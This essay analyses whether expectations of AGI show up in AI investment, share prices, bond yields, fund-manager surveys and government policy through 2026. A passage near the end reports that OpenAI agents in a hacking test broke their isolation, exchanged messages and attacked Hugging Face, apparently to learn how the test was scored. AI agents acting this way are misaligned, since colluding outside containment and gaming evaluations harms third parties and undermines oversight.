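Companies spend much more on AI than they currently earn from it, so their investors must be counting on future developments, though not necessarily AGI. An investor may buy into AI companies for their present revenue, because she expects them to grow as other successful technology companies have, or because she thinks AGI will make its owners enormously rich. Many investors probably have several of these reasons, and hardly any disclose how much each one matters to them.

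### Revenue, growth and the bet on AGI

By the middle of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned more than $700 billion of capital expenditure (capex) for the year, mostly on data centres and chips, up from a little over $400 billion in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI take in far less. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. That pace would bring in $68 billion a year. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, so the true figure is unclear. If the lower figure is right, the two laboratories were taking in about $120 billion a year, roughly a sixth of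 the four companies' planned capex.

This comparison makes the spending look worse than it is, because a data centre earns money for several years and the four companies also use theirs for search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers. If the equipment lasts six years on average and investors want a 10% annual return, $700 billion of it has to bring in about $160 billion a year after running costs. The laboratories' present revenue couldn't cover that even if they spent nothing on staff, and the $700 billion pays for only one year's construction. Present revenue can therefore explain only part of the spending.

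Ordinary growth could explain most of the rest. If the two laboratories' combined revenue doubled in each of the next two years, it would reach about $470 billion, and Anthropic's has just grown twelvefold in one year. AGI isn't needed to justify Anthropic's share price either. When the company went public in November, the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised revenue. If its revenue grows fivefold over three years, a quarter of that revenue is profit, and investors then pay 25 times profit, the company would be worth about $2.1 trillion. To an investor who wants a 10% annual return, that is worth about $1.6 trillion today.

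An investor who forecasts this kind of growth may never mention AGI, but she still expects AI to take over a lot of paid work. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so her expectation starts to overlap with an expectation of AGI.

An investor's bet on AGI is easier to recognise when she would buy at almost any price. Suppose she sees a 5% chance that AGI will make a company's shares worth 30 times what they cost. That chance alone is worth one and a half times the price, so on average she gains by buying, even if she loses everything in the other 95% of cases. Next quarter's revenue would hardly matter to her. Anthropic's prospective shareholders gave more weight to the company's finances. In early October they thought it might be worth as much as $2 trillion, but they lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after it briefed them on its finances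 later that month, The Paypers reports.

Nvidia's share price is even harder to explain as a bet on AGI. On November 12, its shares cost 12 times the company's expected earnings, the lowest ratio since 2012, according to AsiaOne's *Wall Street ends lower as Nvidia CEO resigns; US yields up* (2026). Investors usually pay so little when they expect profits to fall or stop growing. If they were confident that someone would soon build AGI on Nvidia's chips, they would probably have paid more, unless they also expected rivals or governments to take most of the profit.

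Today's revenue partly depends on expectations, because some of it comes from investors' money. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) notes that Nvidia has invested in many of the companies that buy its chips. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a laboratory that spends all of it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records $10 billion in sales, an arrangement critics call circular financing. An outsider may take those sales as proof of present demand, though they exist only because Nvidia bet on the laboratory's future.

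### The AGI clause

For several years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract under which they could gain or lose a great deal of money depending on when AGI arrived. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology, excluding AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. OpenAI therefore had reason to prefer a less demanding definition of AGI than Microsoft would. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's early investors.

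Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI, which OpenAI could previously decide alone. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies changed the revenue terms again. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of how far its technology has advanced, up to a total cap.

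Most of the money that once depended on when AGI arrives therefore no longer does, though the companies may still expect AGI as soon as they did before. Because AGI has so many competing definitions, a contract that requires billions of dollars to change hands when it arrives is likely to end in court. A fixed date is much safer for both sides.

### Measuring a reaction

Researchers can use an event study to test whether an announcement moved a share price. They first estimate what the price would have done anyway, using the share's "beta", or how much it usually moves when the whole market moves by 1%. The abnormal return is what is left over:

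abnormal return = actual return − beta × market return

If a share with a beta of 1.5 rises 9% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 9 − 1.5 × 1 = 7.5%. Researchers then compare this with how much the share's abnormal returns usually vary. If their standard deviation is 2.5%, an abnormal return of 7.5% is three times that and unlikely to be chance.

On September 24, 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's Apsara conference in Hangzhou that AGI was certain to come and was only a step towards artificial superintelligence. Alibaba's shares in Hong Kong rose about 9% that day, while the city's main index rose a little over 1%.

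However, Wu also announced that Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already planned for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The same day, the company announced a partnership with Nvidia and released a new model. The abnormal return reflects all of this news. An investor who didn't believe in superintelligence could still have bought the shares because she thought Nvidia's software would attract cloud customers. To isolate the effect of the prediction, a researcher would need to know the minute of each announcement, or find days when executives talked about superintelligence and announced nothing else.

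Event studies of the best-known AGI forecasts are also limited because OpenAI still has no public share price and Anthropic had none until November 2026. Researchers have had to use the shares of suppliers, partners and rivals instead, but news that is good for a laboratory can be bad for those companies.

### DeepSeek and Altman's "bubble" remark

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 1.5%. With a beta of 2, meaning that Nvidia's shares tend to move twice as much as the index, the market's decline would explain a fall of about 3%. The remaining abnormal return of about −14% was far beyond the stock's usual fluctuations.

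Most commentators blamed the fall in Nvidia's share price on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a reasoning model called R1. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost less than $6 million, and investors feared that laboratories would need far fewer chips than expected. But anyone who expected cheaper training to speed up research should have expected AGI sooner, even if they also thought Nvidia was worth less. Nvidia's share price is therefore a poor measure of when investors expect AGI.

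The timing is also odd, because DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and published the training cost in December. Many investors may have noticed only when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart that weekend. If so, they were partly reacting to one another's attention, which fits a change of mood or an information cascade better than a response to new evidence.

The effect of Sam Altman's remark about a bubble is harder to establish. In mid-August 2025 he told a group of reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Nvidia fell about 3.5% and the software company Palantir about 9% on the following Tuesday, two trading days after journalists published his comments. That delay gives some reason to doubt that the remark was the main cause. By then, newspapers were also reporting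 a study in which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claimed that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had produced no measurable return, and investors were waiting for a speech by the head of the US Federal Reserve.

Altman's remark is also consistent with his forecasts. Someone can expect AGI within a few years and still think most AI start-ups are overvalued, because only a few companies may profit from AGI.

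### The November 2026 fall

AI shares did much worse in November 2026. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about circular financing, the leadership crisis at Nvidia and Democratic gains in the midterm elections, none of which is directly about when AGI will arrive.

The table applies the event-study formula to three days that month, assuming Nvidia has a beta of 2. The November 23 figures are from early trading.

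| Date | Main news | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Nvidia's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 5 | Investors react to the midterms | Down over 9% | −4.4% | About zero |
| November 12 | Jensen Huang resigns as chief executive | −4.3% | −0.35% | −3.6% |
| November 23 | Nvidia's board reinstates him | +27.8% | +4.1% | About +20% |

The near-zero result for November 5 is misleading. Nvidia fell by more than 9%, but so much of the American market now depends on AI that the index fell heavily as well. Subtracting the market's return therefore removes some of the effect being measured. Researchers could instead compare AI companies with companies that have little to do with AI.

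The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months* (2026) describes investors' fear that the new Congress would regulate AI more strictly and slow the building of data centres. Opposition to data centres had grown in some of the states the Democrats won. An index of chipmakers fell more than 12%, and the data centre companies IREN and Applied Digital fell more than 14%, while Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2.2% each. This pattern fits a fear of regulation well, since a loss of faith in AGI should have made Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, fall further.

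The S&P 500 had its largest rise in three months on November 4, the day after the elections. Either investors took a day to react to the implications for data centres, or something else contributed to the fall.

METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic also came out on November 5. A small effect on share prices would be impossible to detect on such a day, and a researcher who knew nothing about the elections might attribute the $3 trillion fall in American companies' market value to evidence of faster AI progress. The report could have moved share prices up or down, because faster progress raises both expected revenue and the chance of strict regulation.

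Huang resigned a week later, after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. Nvidia fell that day, while its competitors AMD and Broadcom each rose more than 5%. Investors seem to have moved money from Nvidia to other chipmakers, which they probably would not have done if they had lost confidence in AI. Nvidia lost nearly 23% the following week, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia stock surges 33% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (2026). Its board turned down Huang's offer to return during that week, but the company also published quarterly results, and journalists reported on the suspected diversion of its chips to China.

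The rise on November 23 is the best evidence that a single executive can matter to the price of AI shares. Nvidia was up 33% at one point, which added between $900 billion and $1 trillion to its value, and CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, rose 26.7%. Investors may have been responding partly to the return of Huang, their most prominent optimist, who had claimed in March that AGI already existed, but they also had more practical reasons to buy. Ali Ghodsi of Databricks had argued earlier that month that Huang acted as a financial backstop for AI companies. President Trump also took credit for the reinstatement, and Huamani and Madhani report that he said his administration had assured the board there were no national security concerns. Shareholders therefore learned on the same day that Huang was back and that the government wouldn't oppose him.

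The recovery ended the next day, when Nvidia and Anthropic both lost ground amid lingering questions about the AI boom, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026). By December 1, Nvidia was still about 34% below its October record. The wider market lost much less. In November, the S&P 500 fell about 3% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq almost 4%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*.

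### How investors received Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, between Huang's resignation and his return. For the first time, ordinary investors could buy shares in a company whose main business is building frontier models. Vijay Valecha of the brokerage Century Financial said people were watching the listing as a "verdict on the wider AI trade", according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

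Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering (IPO). A private sale brought in another $26 billion. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available, though buyers often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their request.

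A 17% gain on the first day is roughly average for an American IPO, because banks usually set the price below what buyers would pay. This one was more impressive because the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both fell over 2% that day. But a new share has no trading history from which to estimate a beta, so nobody can calculate a proper abnormal return.

The strong demand for Anthropic's shares also didn't spread to other AI companies. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) reported that chipmakers led that day's losses, with Nvidia and AMD among the worst. If investors had taken the demand as a sign that AGI was closer, they would probably have bought shares in Anthropic's suppliers too. They may instead have sold chip shares to pay for Anthropic shares, or because they expected interest rates to rise, since markets priced in a 94% chance of a rate rise in December.

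Anthropic's share price has since moved far more than any published AGI forecast. It briefly fell below $83 the following week, then reached $110.76 on December 1, a rise of more than a third within days. On November 30, as the shares climbed past $100, Dario Amodei published the second part of his essay on slowing AI down. Investors evidently kept buying, but AI shares were rising generally at the time, so we can infer little from this about how investors regard a slowdown.

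Analysts at PitchBook, which collects data on private investments, valued the shares at $79. They expect 2027 to be the weakest year in their forecast, partly because employees and early investors will gradually become free to sell.

### The interest-rate test

Interest rates may be a better measure than share prices of whether investors expect AGI to transform the whole economy, because share prices depend on which company wins, how much the government taxes it and who runs it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) summarises an argument by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect either enormous growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money.

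Economists often write the relationship as

r = ρ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption. The symbol ρ stands for time preference, or how much people prefer having something now to having it next year. The symbol γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

If time preference is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If they come to believe there is a 10% chance that AGI will raise growth to 10%, expected growth becomes 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, and the interest rate rises by 0.8 percentage points to 3.8%. A more exact calculation gives a rise of about 0.75 points, because money matters more to people in the futures where they are poorer. A 1% chance each year that everyone dies would have a similar effect, because it acts like an extra percentage point of time preference.

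The effect on interest rates depends on when the fast growth might start. If it couldn't start for five years, the rate on a 10-year bond would rise by about half as much as if growth could start immediately, and the rate on a 30-year bond would rise by about five-sixths as much. Researchers therefore look mainly at long-term bonds.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that countries where people expect faster growth tend to have higher long-term real interest rates. One advantage of this test is that bond investors, unlike people who answer surveys, lose money if they are wrong. But many other things affect interest rates. On November 12, the yield on 10-year US government bonds rose by almost 0.12 percentage points to about 5.1%. AsiaOne attributes this to Trump's remark that America didn't need a deal with Iran, with which it had been at war since February. Oil prices had risen and investors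 feared inflation. Someone who saw only the high yield could mistake it for a sign that investors expected AGI.

### Bond yields around model releases

In a 2025 study that Björkegren describes and extends, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to separate AI from these other influences by looking at yields around major language model releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They tracked yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, because information can leak early and investors may take time to understand what a model can do.

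Long-term yields fell around model releases in 2023 and 2024, by a total of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average yield of around 4.25%. They should have risen if better models made people expect AGI sooner. In the interest-rate model, a fall that large would mean investors had either lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by between 0.6 and 3 percentage points or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extreme abundance or extinction by 3 points. Over the same period, forecasters on Metaculus were moving their dates for AGI earlier.

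Almost all the models in that study were closed, meaning that the companies did not release the trained models. Björkegren added more "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. His sample has 23 open and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points after the median closed release, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by about 0.1 points after the median open release. When he combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

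Releases had become so frequent that many of the 30-day windows overlapped. Björkegren therefore also used a regression, which lets several releases contribute to the same day's change and measures each effect relative to the general trend in yields. The estimated effects were similar but slightly larger. The difference between open and closed models was the most reliable finding. In some tests, he had trouble distinguishing the rise after open releases from the trend.

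These changes are small compared with the effect in the worked example. In that example, each extra percentage point in the chance of 10% growth adds 0.08 points to the interest rate, so a 0.1-point change would mean investors had changed their estimate of that chance by a little over one percentage point.

A more basic reason to doubt that beliefs about AGI caused the pattern is that Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around open and closed releases. If news about AGI were driving yields, both kinds of release should have pushed them in the same direction. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yields between times when forecasters moved the date for AGI earlier and times when they moved it later. The model's capability didn't matter much either. With only 47 releases, he could have missed a modest effect, but the comparison of earlier and later forecasts is the most direct test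 of AGI expectations in either study, and it doesn't support the idea that they move bond yields.

Investors may have been thinking about who would benefit from AI, since open models could spread the gains across the economy and closed ones could concentrate them in a few companies. Businesses might also borrow more to run open models on their own computers, which would push yields up even if no one expected AGI. Yields moved less on inflation-protected bonds, so some of the movement probably came from inflation expectations, which a test of real interest rates should exclude.

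The results could also be a coincidence of timing. Both studies assume that companies choose release dates for reasons unrelated to anything else that moves yields. Björkegren's pattern could arise if open releases happened to fall in weeks when yields were rising anyway and closed releases in weeks when they were falling. The single-day rise after Trump's remark about Iran was larger than the median effect of a release over six weeks, so a few unlucky dates in such a small sample could affect the results.

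Even perfect data on yields might not reveal what investors think about AGI. Someone who expects AI to take her job has a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2028 can't easily profit from higher rates. She would have to bet against government bonds for years, and an ordinary recession could ruin her before she was proved right. Such people may be too few, and have too little money, to affect the market for US government debt. Low yields would then show only that most large investors aren't acting on a belief in AGI.

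### What fund managers think

Bank of America's monthly survey of professional fund managers is more direct evidence of what investors think than share prices or bond yields. For the November 2026 survey, the bank questioned 169 people who together manage $461 billion. They answered between November 6, the day after the largest fall in AI shares, and November 12, the day Huang resigned.

| Question | October | November |
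|---|---|---|
| An AI bubble is the biggest "tail risk" (an unlikely but very damaging event) | 23% | 34% |
| A hyperscaler, or giant cloud company, will announce a cut in AI capex within six months | 30% | 52% |
| Share with more technology stocks than their benchmark, minus share with fewer | 37% | 12% |

Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that technology holdings had their steepest monthly fall since June 2006. Managers who thought companies were investing too much outnumbered those who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. Bank of America strategist Michael Hartnett summed up the results as "Euphoria on boom & AI over".

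The 34% of fund managers who chose an AI bubble were naming the risk that worried them most, and they don't necessarily think AI is a bubble. According to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026), a disorderly rise in bond yields had been the leading worry in September and October, so some of the increase for AI may have come from managers worrying less about bonds.

Debt was almost as common a concern. In Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech* (2026), 31% of managers named a credit crisis at the hyperscalers as the biggest tail risk. Companies that borrow to build data centres are more vulnerable to a disappointing few years than those that use their own profits, because loans have to be repaid on schedule whether or not AGI arrives.

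Yet only 3% of these managers forecast a recession within a year. They were also still heavily involved in AI, since 39% named owning semiconductor shares as the most crowded trade, though this was down from 82% in July. Some Wall Street strategists were more optimistic. Those at Morgan Stanley thought AI spending could make 2027 a year to take more risk, and those at Goldman Sachs expected the S&P 500 to rise 17% in 12 months.

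Bank of America doesn't seem to have asked about AGI, but managers who thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably exist in 2027 would be unlikely to complain that companies were building too many data centres. The AI Futures Project published that forecast on November 10, while the survey was still open. Fund managers were becoming more cautious about AI in the same week that some of its closest observers became more convinced that a transformation was near. Either the managers hadn't seen METR's evidence from Anthropic, or they had and doubted that shareholders would receive much of the benefit.

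### Can the spending make AGI arrive sooner?

Sociologists of expectations argue that a promise can attract the money that helps it come true. Anthropic's share sales in November raised $107.3 billion, more than a year and a half of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

How much investment affects the arrival of AGI depends on what AGI requires. Suppose the only requirement is 100 times the computing power that laboratories now use to train their largest models. If investors fund a fourfold increase each year, laboratories will reach that level in a little over three years. If money becomes scarce and computing power only doubles each year, they will need between six and seven years. In this example, lower spending would delay AGI by more than three years, which is far more than most people have changed their forecasts in response to a single model.

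AGI may need an idea that nobody has had yet. More computing power would still help by letting researchers run more experiments, but simple arithmetic would no longer be enough to estimate the delay. Chip factories also take years to increase production, and data centres need electricity. When supplies are limited, some of the extra money only raises prices. Laboratories also use many of their chips to serve paying customers instead of training new models.

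The process can also run in reverse. If cloud companies cut their capex, as most of the surveyed fund managers expected at least one to do, laboratories would find it harder to get computing power and progress might slow. Sceptics could then cite the slowdown as proof that they were right, even if the spending cuts had caused it.

Existing contracts would probably soften such a reversal. Anthropic can't cancel most of its long-term cloud computing commitments, so its suppliers have some assurance that it will keep paying for their chips after investors lose enthusiasm. But if Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, those commitments could make it much harder for the company to survive.

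Investors can bring AGI closer without believing in it. A fund manager who wants only steady growth from office software pays for the same data centres as someone betting on superintelligence, and a laboratory can use them to run office software or to work towards superintelligence.

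## Do expectations of AGI change government policy?

Governments, like investors, can pay for data centres without believing in AGI. A minister may want more computing power because she expects machines to match human abilities within a few years, or because a rival country is building more and domestic companies are asking for it. To show that an expectation of AGI changed a policy, we would need a document in which officials cite that expectation, a later decision consistent with it, and no other explanation that fits the decision equally well.

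Other explanations for a government's decision are usually easy to find, and they can make the decision almost worthless as evidence of what officials believe. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a government expects AGI soon. The government would build a giant data centre with probability 80% if it expected AGI soon, and with probability 70% if it didn't but wanted to keep up with its rivals. When the government announces the data centre, the observer should raise her estimate only to 53%. If the probability of building it without expecting AGI soon were 10% instead, the announcement would raise her estimate to 89%.

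### A budget speech in Brussels

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, recalled in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (May 2025) that when officials negotiated the EU's current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time and had allocated 90% of the current budget from the start. Less than 4% was flexible. AI was one of her examples of things planners can't foresee, along with storms, floods and heatwaves.

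The 2050 date had some basis, since it was the median answer of the most-cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. "Next year" was much harder to support, because conference authors surveyed five months before the speech did not expect an even chance of high-level machine intelligence until 2042. Approaching human reasoning is, however, a vaguer and probably lower standard than high-level machine intelligence.

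In November 2025 more than 70 scientists asked the EU Commission President to retract her statement about AI, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. A week later *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) put the number of signatories at more than 200. According to the letter, quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the Commission disclosed after a lengthy process that it had relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman. The signatories dismissed these as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also thought relying on executives could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate those executives' companies (The National, 2025).

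A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission wasn't predicting human-level AI next year and had meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This is hard to reconcile with von der Leyen's words, unless she meant that AI would come close to human reasoning but might then take years to reach it.

The disclosure is unusually direct evidence that executives' statements changed what a senior politician told an official audience. The Paris AI summit in February 2025 may have contributed. Von der Leyen spoke there, and Amodei was in the city that week repeating his forecast of Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027.

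It is much harder to show that the forecast changed the budget. In the same speech, von der Leyen said the EU had struggled to find emergency money during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Commission proposed a more flexible budget two months later, and it would probably have done so even if nobody had mentioned AI.

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published the month before the speech, is a better candidate for a policy influenced by expectations of AGI. The Commission expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap in capabilities towards AGI, which it described as matching human abilities on complex and varied tasks. It used this to argue for "AI gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced processors each, compared with up to 25,000 in the EU's best AI supercomputers. It hoped to mobilise €20 billion in public and private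 money for up to five gigafactories. It also cited progress towards AGI as a reason to help AI companies raise capital.

However, von der Leyen had already announced the €20 billion in Paris, and officials gave other reasons for spending it in the plan. They wanted Europe to compete with other powers, depend less on foreign technology and design its own chips. A government with those aims might have built gigafactories even if it did not expect AGI for decades.

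The schedule also suggests that the planners didn't expect human-like reasoning in 2026. The Commission planned to open the formal competition for gigafactories only at the end of 2025. A year after the plan's launch, the EU had 19 smaller "AI factories", but the gigafactories were still being planned, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. This pace is more typical of ordinary industrial policy, although gigafactories that open after AGI arrives could still be useful for running it.

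### Opposite conclusions in Washington

American officials have used AGI to argue for very different policies. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the bipartisan commission, which advises Congress on China, voted for the report.

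The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multi-year government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Beyond that, the commissioners offered no specific investment strategies, according to Tong in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

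The report's definition of AGI was muddled, since it covered both systems as good as people and systems better than the sharpest minds at every task. The recommendation on AGI included no date. The full report is nearly 800 pages long but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with this recommendation, and contains no evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

Rivalry with China explains the recommendation at least as well as any belief about timelines, because studying that rivalry is the commission's job. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, linked the proposal to a bipartisan desire to outcompete China. The recommendation could also have helped to create the race it assumed, because Chinese officials would have had a reason to start a similar programme if they took it as a sign of American policy.

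Congress doesn't seem to have created the AGI programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His order also compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose was to speed up scientific research with AI and government data.

Two White House advisers on AI have publicly rejected the idea that AGI is imminent. Two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, David Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

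Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints Sacks's post in full. Sacks argued that no model had pulled away from the rest, citing as evidence that five American companies kept overtaking one another and that their models were becoming more specialised. He thought that open models could provide 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost, and that people would still have to set AI's goals, give it context and check its work. He compared the situation to Goldilocks but acknowledged that it could change.

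Krishnan's description of the competition was mostly fair. The economist Tyler Cowen, who reprinted the post, agreed that GPT-5 counted against the more extreme scenarios. But close competition is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive than about whether one company will dominate, because several companies could get there at about the same time. Krishnan's claim was too strong, since hardly anyone had given AGI an even chance of existing by August 2025, and its absence that month couldn't prove forecasters wrong.

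The administration's light approach to regulation predates both advisers' statements, so they cannot explain it. Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order in January 2025, and in July he published a plan that emphasised faster development. The statements fit better with two decisions he made in December 2025, when he allowed Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to China and told federal officials to challenge state AI laws. An adviser who expected AGI within two years would probably have found the chip sales harder to accept. But Nvidia had lobbied for the sales, and the United States was negotiating with China over trade, so Trump might have approved them whatever his advisers thought about AGI.

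### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

International AI summits moved away from safety over roughly the same period in which many forecasters brought forward their dates for AGI.

| Summit | Official name | What participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
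| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Governments backed "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries and organisations backed inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Governments endorsed wider access to AI and its benefits, including a voluntary charter on spreading the technology |

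The Bletchley summit is probably the best example of concern about very advanced AI changing policy. A week before it, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, warned that in the most extreme cases people could lose control of a superintelligent AI. His government had already set aside £100 million for a group to study the most advanced models, and it turned that group into the first national AI safety institute. Britain also wanted influence and investment, but it could have sought both with a more ordinary technology conference. Sunak was responding to a possible danger, though, rather than to a prediction of when AI would become that advanced. He called the loss of control unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over it.

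The Seoul summit's agenda covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety, but the promises companies made there were more specific than anything in the Bletchley declaration. The companies agreed to describe in advance which risks would be intolerable, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

At the Paris summit, US vice-president JD Vance began his speech by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He wanted to talk about opportunity. The French government used the summit to attract investment in data centres, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched a plan there to mobilise €200 billion for AI. India organised its summit around "people, planet and progress", and one of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

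The hosts' interests and the change of American president explain these agendas' shift away from safety better than the expected date of AGI does. France and India wanted more AI built and used at home, and the Trump administration saw safety rules as an obstacle. If the expected date of AGI had determined the agendas, safety should have become more prominent in them.

Expecting AGI soon could also have contributed to the change, because a politician who expects AGI may want her country to own part of it. This seems to have been part of von der Leyen's reasoning when she argued for gigafactories. Governments can therefore respond to the same forecast with opposite policies, so a summit's agenda is poor evidence of when its participants expect AGI.

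### Mythos and the June order

In 2026 American policy changed after AI models did things that alarmed officials. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) attributes the order to concerns about Mythos, a model Anthropic had kept from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software.

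An earlier version of the order had allowed 90 days. Politico called the change the AI industry's latest victory against heavier federal oversight, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Trump had planned to sign the earlier version on May 21, with company executives present, but cancelled the event. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, Newsday reported.

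It seems that a new capability prompted the order, rivalry with China delayed it, and lobbying probably helped to shorten the review. None of this required anyone to believe that AGI was near. An official who expects AI to remain an ordinary tool for decades could still want to inspect a model that finds unknown security flaws and combines them into an attack without human help.

The government also had conflicting aims. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that large technology companies agreed that spring to share their models with the government for national security reasons, but that the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to loosen its safeguards on military use. When Anthropic resisted, the defence secretary labelled it a "supply chain risk".

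By mid-June, US authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models, Hürriyet Daily News reported. At the G7 summit in France that month, where Amodei was a guest, von der Leyen called for Europe and the United States to be strong partners in AI so that Europeans could safely use the best models. The block had given her a more immediate reason than any forecast to worry about Europe's dependence on American AI.

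### After the Hugging Face break-in

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. People can regard this as a serious failure of control without relying on a forecast about AGI.

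The incident does not explain everything governments did afterward, because officials had started some of that work earlier. In the first week of August, the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a framework for reviewing frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). Trump had ordered officials to create it in June. The EU had planned since adopting the AI Act in 2024 to begin enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Two days before that date, McNeil (2026) reported on a new team of 38 officials in Brussels under the headline *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, which presented the team as a reaction to growing danger.

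The US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the laboratories, which an official confirmed in September, had also begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Axios reported. The break-in may have made all of this work more urgent without prompting it.

In the autumn, the laboratory employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei's essay with a similar title made arguments for slowing AI more prominent. The Associated Press reported that on September 23 Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks.

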